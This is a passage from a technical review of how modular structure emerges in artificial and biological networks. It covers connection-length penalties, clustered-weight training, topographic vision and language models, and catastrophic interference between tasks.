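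Soligo and colleagues also swapped units, but their penalty grew with the logarithm of 1 + (length − 0.95) × |weight|. If length − 0.95 is 1, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39 and a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases, so the logarithm favors few connections more strongly. They introduced the penalty partway through training, then deleted the smallest weights and trained further without the penalty.

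As λ rose, separate pathways for horizontal and vertical movement appeared first in the later layers, while the first layer still shared information between them. The three-dimensional task also produced a pathway for the third axis. At high λ, the pathways separated completely in the obstacle tasks, but in the key task they still shared the input that identifies the correct key, which both pathways need. Swapping also moved the inputs for each axis next to the corresponding moves.

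To disable a module, Soligo and colleagues replaced all its parameters with −50. In a strongly penalized network for the key task (λ = 0.12), this gave a clear double dissociation:

| | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Vertical module disabled | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Horizontal module disabled | 97% | 3% | 39% |

The separation was weaker at λ = 0.02, where disabling the horizontal module only reduced left/right moves from 50% to 28%.

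Soligo and colleagues also argue that the remaining modules still make good decisions, because disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the share of moves that ended in failure. This is weak evidence, since far fewer moves ended the episode, whether in failure or at the goal. When they disabled the forward/backward module in the three-dimensional task, the share of up/down moves that failed fell from 8.6% to 2.1%, but the share that reached the goal fell from 29.7% to 1.2%.

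They found the modules with a program that groups units by their connections and then merges groups, partly to match a second grouping based on which units are active together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the agreement between the two groupings rose from 0.24 at λ = 0.01 to 0.83 at λ = 0.13. Merging groups to improve the match accounts for part of these scores. A standard method that uses only connections gave a smaller rise, from 0.17 to 0.38. In separate tests, weighting the penalty by length improved the agreement, but swapping did not. Both made the modules more isolated, though they made less difference under strong penalties, probably because a very sparse network almost inevitably forms separate pathways.

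When modules emerged, success had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle tasks and 0.8% in the key task. Stronger penalties made the obstacle networks rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until they used the goal alone. The networks therefore gained some of their clarity by ignoring information that the task requires. When λ rose further, both sparsity and success collapsed.

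How strong the penalty can be without hurting performance depends on the task. In the video game Pong, it had almost no effect on the agents' scores up to about λ = 0.05, but above that some runs did much worse. The Pong network formed only one module, because the paddle moves along a single axis. But the network was sparse enough to make it visible that the agent relied on its opponent's position, a flaw that earlier researchers had also found. Agents retrained without that input could still win every game.

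### Training directly for clustered weights

Training can also reward clustered weights without giving units positions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this made small networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simple version. They divided the units on each side of a layer into four equal groups and rewarded a high value of

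C = sum of squared weights inside groups / sum of all squared weights

Random weights give a C of about 0.25. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes of further training.

The effect on interpretability was mixed. In an image classifier, the circuits for each category had about 38% fewer parameters than those in an ordinary network. The connections between groups made up a tiny share of the network, so removing them cannot explain the reduction. Golechha's earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), had also found that the groups learned different circuits for different categories. But the later work found that arbitrary groups of units in ordinary networks specialised in categories just as much. In Gemma, a language model trained further on chemistry questions, the groups did not specialise by topic, and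 performance fell. The results for GPT-2 are hard to use, since one part of the paper implies that a single group can usually make the right prediction and another part implies the opposite.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compared this approach with one that acts on activity instead of weights. Their method also splits a layer into groups, but only the most active group stays on for each image. Two extra terms in the loss favour a clear choice of group for each image and equal use of all groups overall. With four groups on 100 categories of photographs, the results were:

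| | Accuracy | Information about the category in the most active group (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competing groups | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Clustering the weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point here and not at all on a second dataset, although Rossigneux and Haroun write that it damages accuracy. Their main finding is that clustering barely affected which group responded most to which category.

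Clustered weights did better in their ablations. They assigned each category to the group that responded to it most often, then removed that group. With clustered weights, this lowered accuracy in one layer by 21.9 percentage points more on the group's own categories than on other categories. The gap was 11.0 points for competing groups and 10.6 for ordinary training. In the next layer, the gaps were 13.9, 18.2 and 6.8 points respectively. So clustered weights may produce some specialisation that the information score misses. However, the categories were spread unevenly across groups, and in the second of these layers most belonged to one or two groups.

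### What distance should mean in a transformer

Most of these networks are tiny, and a length penalty is harder to apply to larger language models. Gao and colleagues could make transformers sparse without giving units positions, but a length penalty has to define how far apart two units are. This is harder in a transformer than in a simple layered network, where each layer passes its output only to the next. Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it, so an early layer can send information directly to a much later one.

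Liu and colleagues gave each entry in the stream one position for the whole network, so swapping two entries means swapping them in every layer. An entry that an early layer uses for grammar and a later layer uses for arithmetic would have to be close to both sets of units. Attention restricts swaps further, because units can only be swapped within the same attention head, although whole heads can also be swapped. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the stream, because it conflicts with sparsity. Their two-layer transformer worked without it, but large models usually need it to train reliably.

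Distance can also be defined only within layers. *Topoformer* (2025) uses local connections inside each layer of a BERT-type language model, and reports that language features became spatially organised with little loss of performance. This organisation need not be modular, because responses can change gradually across a layer without any boundary between parts. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) trains the units' positions along with the weights, and divides all distances by their average so that the penalty does not grow or shrink merely because the units move.

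Both approaches still assign positions to individual units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) investigates whether modules appear after rotating a network's activity, even when single units show none. A module that occupies a subspace spanning many units would have no location under any of these definitions of distance.

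## Spatially arranged recurrent networks and topographic vision models

Neuroscientists also train networks whose units have positions, to explain why brains are laid out as they are. In the human visual system, for example, neurons that respond strongly to faces cluster in patches, and so do neurons that respond to places. If a network develops a similar layout when it learns a task under a simple spatial rule, such a rule may help explain the brain's layout.

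Recurrent models usually penalize long connections, while most recent models of vision reward neighbouring units for being alike. The two rules can have similar effects. *Beyond topography* (2025) describes small networks that Jacobs and Jordan trained in 1992 with a penalty that grew with the size of each weight and the distance it spanned. Adjacent units in these networks came to respond to similar things.

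### Penalizing distance and communication

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent networks in 2023. Members of the same group used the design again in a larger comparison, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*. Each network has 100 units, evenly spaced in a box of 5 × 5 × 4, and any unit can connect to any other. Training minimises

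total loss = error on the task + γ × sum over connections of |weight × distance × communicability|

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Communicability measures how easily signals can pass between two units by any route:

communicability = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here A is the table of weights, rescaled so that a few very large ones do not dominate, and I stands for each unit's link to itself. A covers direct connections, A² covers two-step routes, A³ covers three-step routes, and so on, with longer routes counting less. A connection with a weight of 0.5 and a length of 2 has a penalty of 0.2 if the communicability of its two units is 0.2, and a penalty of 0.8 if their communicability is 0.8. Training therefore pushes hardest against long connections between units that already communicate well.

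The task requires short-term memory. The network receives the location of a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps, then nothing for 10. It then receives two options for another 20 steps and has to choose the one closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with the full penalty and 1,000 with a plain L1 penalty, at a range of strengths, and reported on those with accuracy above 90%. They also trained networks to recognise spoken digits, 100 of each kind, using units that send brief pulses as neurons do.

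In both types of network, Q rose during training under both penalties, but it rose more under the spatial one. The spatial networks also tend to be small-world, meaning most connections are local but a signal can get from any unit to any other in a few steps. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a score that is about 1 for a random network. Networks with the original design scored roughly 1.5 to 2.5, while plain recurrent networks stayed near 1.

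Individual units in the original networks nevertheless had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of variables. These units are not modular by Dorrell and colleagues' definition, even though the wiring around them is modular.

The spatial penalty also narrowed the range of modular designs, because it concentrates weight on short connections. Sheeran and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight. Among the spatial networks, those with a higher Q had lower entropy. Modular L1 networks had high entropy, which suggests that an L1 penalty permits many different modular arrangements.

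That concentration also makes Q harder to interpret, since short connections raise Q even where there are no boundaries. Suppose 100 units stand in a ring and each connects to the two nearest units on either side. Every part of this ring is alike, yet dividing it into ten equal arcs gives a Q of 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for a random network with as many units and connections. Comparing a spatial network with ordinary random networks is therefore not enough, and a fairer comparison would use random networks with equally short connections.

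### Clusters in function and in space

*Growing Brains* examines both what the units in a recurrent network do and how they connect. Liu, Khona, Fiete and Tegmark placed 400 units on a square grid and trained the network with the length penalty and unit swaps of brain-inspired modular training. The network learned 20 simple tasks, modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys and built from a common set of subtasks. The researchers then measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task and grouped units with similar profiles into functional clusters.

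Only about 100 units mattered for the tasks, and the units of each functional cluster lay close together on the grid. Compared with 10,000 shuffles of the important units' positions, the trained network had more compact clusters and significantly fewer isolated units, which have no immediate neighbour from their own cluster. Networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty did not differ from their shuffled versions. A set of 84 harder tasks gave similar results.

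But an L1 network was very unlikely to pass this test, because its units' positions have no effect on its training. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. et al., 2024) reports that functional clusters also form in recurrent networks without any spatial penalty. So the experiment shows that a length penalty brings similar units close together, but not that it makes them specialise.

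The arrangement did not reduce accuracy. On the 20 tasks, networks with the length penalty reached a lower error than L1 networks with the same number of active units or the same total wiring length. The two penalties did about equally well on the 84 tasks, and also when the units were placed in a line instead of on a grid.

### Using the geometry of real brains

Later studies have varied the penalty and replaced the regular grid with measured positions. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) trained networks of different sizes on a foraging task. All of them achieved high accuracy, and stronger penalties made them sparser and more modular while preserving some important long connections. The best penalty range depended on network size.

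Shakiba and colleagues used existing data on the positions, wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They compared eleven kinds of network on three decision tasks. Some used the neurons' real positions, some had starting weights based on correlations in the neurons' activity, and some had a penalty that included communicability. Networks that combined real positions with the original form of communicability reached a modularity (Q) of about 0.4 to 0.5, while less constrained networks stayed near 0.1.

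Accuracy did not depend on this modularity. The most accurate design on all three tasks (98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1%) used a different form of communicability. It was much less modular than the design that came second on the first two tasks and close behind on the third (91.7%, 86.5% and 94.8%). The starting weights contributed most to accuracy, and real neuron positions gave a smaller improvement. It made no significant difference whether each unit received the weights of the neuron whose position it had.

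Human brain geometry has had a similarly mixed effect. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, matched 100 units to regions of the left hemisphere and trained them on a working-memory task. Two of their three designs received input only through visual regions and produced answers only from a separate group of regions. Adding a spatial penalty to this restriction left accuracy about the same (76% against 74%) but nearly halved the training time. Networks with neither constraint learned fastest and reached 92% accuracy.

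Only the spatial networks predicted human brain activity better than chance in scans of people doing a different working-memory task. Scrambling positions while keeping the layout's overall smoothness made the predictions worse. During training, the spatial networks first came to resemble the brain's geometry, then lost some of that resemblance as they mastered the task. In this last phase they became more clustered, but also developed hubs, long connections and more links between clusters. Beyh and colleagues saw signs of modules in the units' activity, but judged these by eye and did not test whether each group had its own function.

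### How a topographic vision model is trained

Topographic models of vision are built to reproduce the maps that neuroscientists find on the surface of the visual cortex. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) started from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and gave almost every layer its own flat sheet. Each sheet matches the estimated area of the corresponding part of the human visual system.

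An image network of this type uses the same weights at every place in the image, so changing one unit also changes many distant ones. That makes it hard for a smooth map to form from an arbitrary layout. Margalit and colleagues therefore arranged the units before the main training. They took a network that had already learned its task, placed units that see the same part of the image close together, and swapped nearby units until neighbours responded alike to striped patterns. They then fixed the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again with

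total loss = task loss + α × sum of the spatial losses of the layers

spatial loss = 1 − correlation between response similarity and 1/(distance + 1)

The response similarity of two units is how strongly their responses to a set of images correlate. The spatial loss compares this similarity with how close the units are, across many pairs. Suppose units A and B are 1 mm apart and unit C is 3 mm from both. If the responses of A and C correlate at 0.8 and those of the other two pairs at 0.1, the most similar pair is not the closest one, and the spatial loss is 1.5. If B and C swap responses, so that A and B become the similar pair, the loss falls to zero.

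The task used no labels. The network learned to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

### Maps, patches and the strength of the spatial term

Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex prefer edges at particular angles. The preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface, except at points called pinwheels, where all the angles meet. A corresponding layer of the model developed smooth maps with pinwheels, as well as maps for colour and for fine and coarse detail. In a later layer, units that preferred faces, bodies, written characters or places formed patches. The table compares the model with networks trained without the spatial term and with real brains:

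| | With spatial term | Without | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the map of preferred angles | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.68 (macaque) |
| Density of pinwheels | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | about 3.1 (macaque) |
| Units sharply tuned to an angle | 20–31% | 35–50% | 45% (macaque) |
| Similarity to the human pattern of category responses | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.72–0.75 (between people) |

The patches did not differ significantly in number or size from those in the brains of eight people, and networks without the spatial term had no patches. As in people, units that preferred faces often lay among those that preferred bodies and were separate from those that preferred places. But the separation between faces and places was stronger than in people, and the model had patches for objects, which were absent from the human data. The spatial term also reduced the share of sharply tuned units,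 which made the model's tuning less like a macaque's.

These results depend on α, the weight of the spatial term. The models formed no organised maps when α was zero, and the maps deteriorated at high values. The best matches to brain data came at 0.1 or 0.25, depending on the measure. Margalit and colleagues chose 0.25 because it fitted the brain data well, so the fit at that value is not an independent prediction. It is still informative that one narrow range suited both an early and a late visual area.

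A stronger spatial term also shortened the wiring needed to connect groups of active units in successive layers, although the loss did not penalize wiring directly. However, it reduced object recognition accuracy, from 48.5% without the spatial term to 43.9% at α = 0.25.

The task also mattered. When Margalit and colleagues trained the network to name objects instead, with the same α, no face patches formed. A spatial term alone is therefore not enough to produce patches, at least at that strength.

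In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) found a region at the side of the human visual cortex where the layout reflects how closely body parts and objects are associated with action. Cortinovis reports in a doctoral thesis that topographic models consistently fail to reproduce this layout, although they capture other parts of the visual system. This may be because the models learn from images and never have to act.

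### Rewarding similar weights

Smoothness can also come from a spatial term that rewards neighbouring units for having similar incoming weights. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) uses this term in all-topographic networks, in which units at different places in the image can learn different features. The networks learned to recognise 565 categories of object.

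These networks also developed smooth maps of preferred angles, and clusters of units for faces, scenes and tools. Their first layer had more varied units near the centre of the image than near the edges, probably because the centre contains more of the information needed to recognise an object. Disabling half the units in the varied regions cut accuracy to 58% of its original level, while disabling half in the uniform regions cut it to 91%. Accuracy therefore depended more on the varied regions, but this does not test for modules, because Lu and colleagues measured overall accuracy and not separate abilities.

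The layout also made the networks behave more like people, who recognise objects better in places where those objects usually appear. The correlation between accuracy at each place and how often an object appears there was 0.56 for people, 0.45 for all-topographic networks and 0.23 for standard image networks.

*Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* compares the two rules directly and reports that, surprisingly, rewarding similar weights made the responses of adjacent units more correlated than rewarding similar responses did. Rewarding similar weights also produced maps of the visual field without any arrangement of the units before training.

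### Language models with a layout

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to text. It places the units of a transformer language model on a flat sheet and trains the model to predict the next token while rewarding nearby units for responding similarly. The units formed clusters that responded to recognisable groups of text and resembled clusters seen in brain scans of the human language system. *Topoformer* uses local connections instead of this reward, and interprets the resulting layout with eight tests of grammar and meaning. Neither paper shows that the clusters work independently of one another.

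### Creating specialised units or gathering them

In the example with A, B and C, the spatial loss fell from 1.5 to zero because two units exchanged roles, but the three units together still responded to the same things. A face patch could form in the same way, if training produces face-selective units anyway and the spatial term only determines where they are.

Several results support this explanation. When Lu and colleagues trained their network without the spatial term, units that preferred faces, scenes or tools still appeared, but they were scattered across the layer. Margalit and colleagues' network without a spatial term matched the human pattern of category responses almost as closely as their topographic network did.

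Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, took the features of an already trained network and laid them out smoothly on a sheet, without changing the features themselves. Regions for faces and scenes still appeared. They argue that such regions in the brain may be parts of one continuous map and need not be separate modules.

Selectivity may not require training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of an untrained image network and still found units that responded selectively to faces (*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*). A unit's selective response to faces is therefore weak evidence that it belongs to a module for recognising them.

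The spatial term does change more than the layout. Margalit and colleagues estimated that a layer uses 27.8 independent patterns of activity without the spatial term and 13.2 with it, compared with 16.7 in people. Individual units also matched small regions of the human visual cortex better with the term. But having fewer independent patterns means that the units became more alike, which does not make one group of units independent of another.

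Work by Dobs and colleagues (2022) suggests a non-spatial reason for specialisation. They trained one ordinary image network to recognise faces and another, with the same design, to recognise objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, each did worse than the other at the task it had not learned. This suggests that the two tasks need different features, although a network usually does worse on a task it was not trained for. Margalit and colleagues mention a more telling result, that specialisation can also arise when one network learns both tasks together. Such a network has no spatial term, so the task demands must be enough to separate some of its units.

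A spatial rule may explain where the brain's face-selective neurons are without explaining why they exist. Their location still matters because a stroke damages one area of tissue, so it can selectively impair face recognition only if the neurons needed for it are close together. In an artificial network, an experimenter can ablate units wherever they are. The experimenter could ablate the same number of face-selective units in networks with and without a spatial term, then test recognition of both faces and objects, to see whether the term makes the two abilities more separate or only moves the units that support them.

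## The case for interference between tasks

An image network with no spatial rule can still develop separate units for faces and objects when it learns both tasks together. One explanation is interference, in which learning or carrying out one task disturbs the units and weights that another task needs. If sharing units and weights does enough harm, evolution or training should favour networks whose tasks share fewer of them.

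### How new learning erases old learning

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe interference can be. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), their network first trained on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right. Then it trained only on the 17 that include a two. Within five rounds of the new sums, it got only 20% of the old ones right. After five more rounds it got 1%, and by the fifteenth round it got none. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. People who learn one list of word pairs and then another forget the first list much more gradually.

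Some of the old knowledge may survive in the weights. Later researchers found that networks could often relearn very quickly what they seemed to have completely forgotten.

The cause is that both sets of sums depend on the same weights. Consider an output that adds up the weights of whichever features are present. Task A's input has features 1 and 2, and the output should be 1. Task B's input has features 2 and 3, and the output should be −1. All the weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes the weights of the features that are present by equal amounts:

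| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 (shared) | Weight 3 | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After further training on B alone | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| After training on both together | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training on B has to lower the output on B from 0.5 to −1, and half of this change comes from the shared weight. As a result, the output on A drops from 1 to 0.25.

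When the network trains on both tasks at every step, task A pushes the shared weight up as much as task B pushes it down. The weight stays at zero, and the network solves each task using that task's own feature. Alternating between the tasks leads to the same weights, but more slowly. Each time the network returns to task A, its error on that task is a quarter of what it was at the previous return.

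Interference produces separate parts in this example only because the tasks conflict. If both target outputs were 1, joint training would give weights of ⅓, ⅔ and ⅓, and the shared weight would be the largest.

### Learning in turn, learning together and acting at once

Forgetting occurs when a network learns tasks one after another, because the loss no longer includes examples of the earlier tasks. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* compared networks that learned two tasks one after the other with networks that learned them interleaved. Sequential learning led to some forgetting and lower accuracy when the tasks conflicted, but the order made little difference when they were similar.

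French describes a similar pattern in rats. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second wait no faster the second time, as if the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had learned both waits together could later switch between them quickly.

Learning tasks together prevents this kind of forgetting, because training keeps correcting errors on every task. Language models learn mostly this way, from text that mixes many subjects, although later training stages use narrower data. Tasks learned together can still push shared weights in opposite directions, and a small network may not have enough units for all of them.

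Doing two tasks at once causes a different problem, which training may not solve. Suppose the network has learned both tasks perfectly, with weights of 1, 0 and −1, and the inputs for A and B arrive together. All three features are then present, so the output is 0, which is wrong for both tasks. Each task would need its own output as well as its own weights. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* tests networks by assigning separate groups of modules to two simultaneous tasks, one of which is to remember a rapidly changing signal. It cites earlier work suggesting that modular networks do well at this because they balance sharing resources against limiting interference.

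### Gene networks that need two patterns

Every cell in an animal has nearly the same genes, but a muscle cell and a skin cell need different ones to be active. The same gene network must therefore be able to settle into several patterns of activity, depending on its starting state. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Espinosa-Soto and Wagner proposed that this requirement produces modules. Espinosa-Soto's later experiments on sparsity built on this work.

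In their model, a gene counts as +1 when active and −1 when inactive, and each connection passes this value on with the same or the opposite sign. A gene becomes active if its inputs add up to more than zero. Suppose gene 1 must be active in both patterns, and an always-active gene activates it. Gene 1 then gains a second activating connection from gene 8, which is active in pattern I and inactive in pattern II. In pattern I, gene 1 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and stays active. In pattern II, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and switches off, so the new connection does harm only when the network must also produce pattern II.

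Espinosa-Soto and Wagner evolved 200 populations of 100 networks. Selection favoured pattern I for 500 generations, then both pattern I and a second pattern for another 1,500. As in the later experiments, each network had ten genes, five of which had the same activity in both patterns. Modularity rose in most populations, and the modules tended to separate these five genes from the other five.

In one example, the best network's Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39. On a scale where 0 is the average Q of 1,000 comparable random networks and 1 is the highest Q among them, its score rose from −0.1 to 0.7.

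The control experiments support the explanation. Modularity did not rise under selection for pattern I alone, without any selection, or when all ten genes differed between the patterns. In the last case, all the genes reverse their activity together, so a connection that helps in one pattern also helps in the other. Adding a third pattern, which split the genes into smaller groups, raised modularity further and increased the number of modules.

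Unlike changing goals, this mechanism does not need the environment to vary, because each network must produce all the patterns in every generation. That makes it a better explanation for body parts whose function has stayed the same for a very long time. Networks also evolved a fourth pattern much faster when it combined the activity of existing modules in a new way than when it was random.

Mutations in the simulation tended to keep each gene at only two or three incoming connections. This sparsity probably helped, since Espinosa-Soto's later experiments showed that it strengthens the effect.

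### Why the modular networks do not take over

Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, found that the effect depends on how evolution is simulated. Their first program copied the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation and chose each parent as the best of three networks. Modularity fell when they added the second pattern. It rose, as in the original study, only after they stopped copying the best networks and chose parents with probability proportional to fitness.

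Even then, modular networks remained relatively rare. Qin and colleagues compared two networks from each run: the fittest of the most modular networks, and the least modular of the fittest ones. The first group had an average Q of 0.50 and a fitness of 0.9482, and the second had a Q of 0.17 and a fitness of 0.9502. The second group had the highest fitness in each run by definition, so the comparison could not have favoured the modular group, although Qin and colleagues call the result surprising. The comparison does show that a network could reach the highest fitness without being very modular.

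A more informative test was to remove all the connections between the two groups of genes in the 40 less modular networks. This raised fitness in 24 of them. In one case, deleting a fifth of the connections raised it from 0.9472 to 0.9502. Deleting the connections one at a time often improved fitness steadily, and mutations were biased towards such deletions, but these improvements did not evolve.

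Qin and colleagues do not have a full explanation. They suspect random variation in the fitness scores, because the program tested each generation from new random starting states, which could hide the small gain from deleting one connection. But fixing the starting states reduced both fitness and modularity, perhaps because the networks got stuck where no single mutation made a difference. Evolution therefore may not remove connections between modules even when interference makes them harmful.

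### Learning which foods are safe

The next experiment added learning within each network's lifetime. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to learn which foods to eat. Each season had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous. A network encountered every food once a day for five days, then the season changed and four other foods appeared. Summer and winter alternated for three years. The program chose the poisonous foods at random for each lifetime, so a network could not inherit the answers. A network did best if it still remembered the summer foods after learning the winter ones.

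The networks learned through neuromodulation, in which some neurons control how fast the connections to other neurons change. Neuromodulation can turn learning on in one part of a network and off in another. Selection favoured performance alone in one condition, and both performance and having few connections in the other. Each condition had 100 runs of 20,000 generations.

A network scored 0.5 for eating everything or nothing and 1 for eating all the nutritious food and no poison. The table shows the median scores, including those from two control experiments:

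| | No connection cost | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Learned weights reset after every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No neuromodulation | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Resetting the weights prevented the networks from retaining anything from one season to the next. This slightly hurt the networks with a connection cost but greatly helped those without one, which did worse with the remains of old learning than when they started afresh.

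Forgetting hurt performance in both conditions of the main experiment, but the networks with a connection cost became more modular, so the pressure to avoid forgetting does not by itself explain their modularity. The cost also raised the modularity score Q from 0.26 to 0.33 in networks without neuromodulation, which learned very little. It can therefore increase modularity even when modules bring almost no benefit.

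It is less clear whether the modules reduced forgetting. Networks evolved with a connection cost had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 for the others, and Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune accept that sparsity may have helped. The modules also did not separate what the network learned for summer from what it learned for winter. In 31% of runs with a connection cost and 4% without, the inputs that signalled reward and punishment were in a different module from the food inputs. This separates the control of learning from what the network learns, which could improve learning in general.

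In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) acknowledge that the earlier work had left its main theory untested, because no network had a module for each season. They used a simpler version of the task, with the same food inputs in both seasons but a separate output for each. They also added a new way of controlling learning, in which two sources at opposite ends of the network released a simulated chemical that affected learning only in nearby units. A different source was active in each season.

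These networks developed a module for each season and almost stopped forgetting. Velez and Clune counted how often a network knew both seasons' foods perfectly at the end of a season. The most they could expect was 400, and the median was 395 without a connection cost and 381 with one. Networks with ordinary neuromodulation scored 84 with or without the cost. That score came from 14 lifetimes in which both seasons happened to have the same rule, so it did not reflect memory.

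The connection cost therefore made no difference to forgetting here. The modules appeared because the researchers placed the chemical sources by hand and assigned one to each season. In preliminary experiments, evolution had difficulty placing similar sources itself. A few networks without the chemical also developed separate modules, and those networks forgot less too, which suggests that the modules themselves protect memory.

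### Networks trained on many tasks

Gradient descent can produce some separation when a network has many tasks and few units. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares recurrent networks trained on one task, on several at once and on several added one at a time. Training on several tasks made the networks more modular than training on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. The networks that learned tasks one at a time were the most modular, and they also kept performing well after losing some of their connections.

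Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, found a similar effect of capacity in networks trained on up to 20 related tasks. With 64 or 32 units, modularity had no clear relation to the number of tasks. With 25 or 16 units, networks trained on more tasks were more modular, although these small networks also performed worse. The study had only five runs of each kind, and the modularity score gave more weight to stronger connections, so some of the rise could come from a few weights becoming very large.

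The type of unit also affects how many units specialise. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes networks of 256 units that learned 11 tasks together, with more than 95% accuracy on each. When two of the tasks were compared, 74% of units had activity that varied much more in one task than in the other if activity could not fall below zero, but only 30% did if it could. The tasks were the same, so task demands alone do not determine how many units specialise. The difference fits Dorrell and colleagues' argument that mixing variables in one unit uses more energy when activity cannot be negative.

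### When separation helps

In other experiments, researchers build the modules in and test whether they help. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) added a module modelled on the cerebellum to recurrent networks. These networks learned faster than ordinary networks with the same number of weights, and their advantage was larger when they learned two tasks at once than when they learned one.

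In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of modularity depends on how a network represents its tasks. Their networks learned where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. A plant's winter position was always a fixed angle away from its summer position. The networks learned this rule for one set of plants (task A), then a rule for new plants (task B), and then returned to task A. Task B's rule was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different.

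Korte and colleagues trained two network designs on 305 sequences of trials and varied the size of the starting weights. One design had a single group of 50 units, while the other had two separate groups of 25, one for each task, which shared an output layer. The researchers measured interference by how far the answers on task A had shifted towards the rule for task B.

With large starting weights, the two designs behaved similarly. With small starting weights, the single network showed much more interference when the rules were very different, while the modular network still performed well on task A. Large starting weights spread the hidden units' activity over many directions, so the tasks can use different ones. When the weights start small, the activity varies in only a few directions, which the tasks have to share. However, the size of the starting weights also affects how training proceeds,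 so the number of directions may not be the only cause.

*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) connects this question to Johnston and Fusi's finding that specialised units emerge most clearly when the input is low-dimensional, but the two results concern different things. In Korte and colleagues' experiment, each plant always had its own input unit, so only the dimensionality of the hidden activity changed. The design also separated the tasks in advance, so the networks could not learn whether to separate them.

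### Avoiding interference without modules

Replay is the simplest alternative. The network keeps training on stored or regenerated examples of old tasks while it learns new ones, so it learns the tasks together instead of one after another. In the example with three weights, this leads to the separate solution, but similar tasks would still share weights. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune point out that replay becomes harder to sustain as the number of old tasks grows.

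Another method protects the weights that matter most to old tasks. While the network learns task B, training minimises

total loss = error on B + λ × sum over weights of importance × (weight − old weight)²

In the example, weights 1 and 2 are important for task A and weight 3 is not. If λ is very large, the first two stay at 0.5 and only weight 3 can change. It falls to −1.5, which gives the right output for B (0.5 − 1.5 = −1) and leaves A's output at 1. The network now does both tasks, and both still use the shared weight.

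Tasks can also use different directions in the activity of the same units. Suppose task A sets two units to (1, 1) and task B sets them to (1, −1). With output weights u and v, the output is u + v for A and u − v for B. If A's output should be 3, training from zero gives u = v = 1.5. If B's should be 1, training on B then raises u to 2 and lowers v to 1, which leaves A's output at 3. Learning B doesn't disturb A because the tasks use separate subspaces, but they share both units, so ablating either one makes both answers wrong.

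French notes that almost all the early remedies for forgetting worked by reducing overlap between representations. One made the most active units more active and the others less active, so each pattern used fewer units. These sparse codes reduced forgetting but tended to generalise less well. In very regular domains, training the network beforehand on a random sample of examples could eliminate forgetting, because new examples then resembled those it had already learned.

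### Does interference create modules or only favour them?

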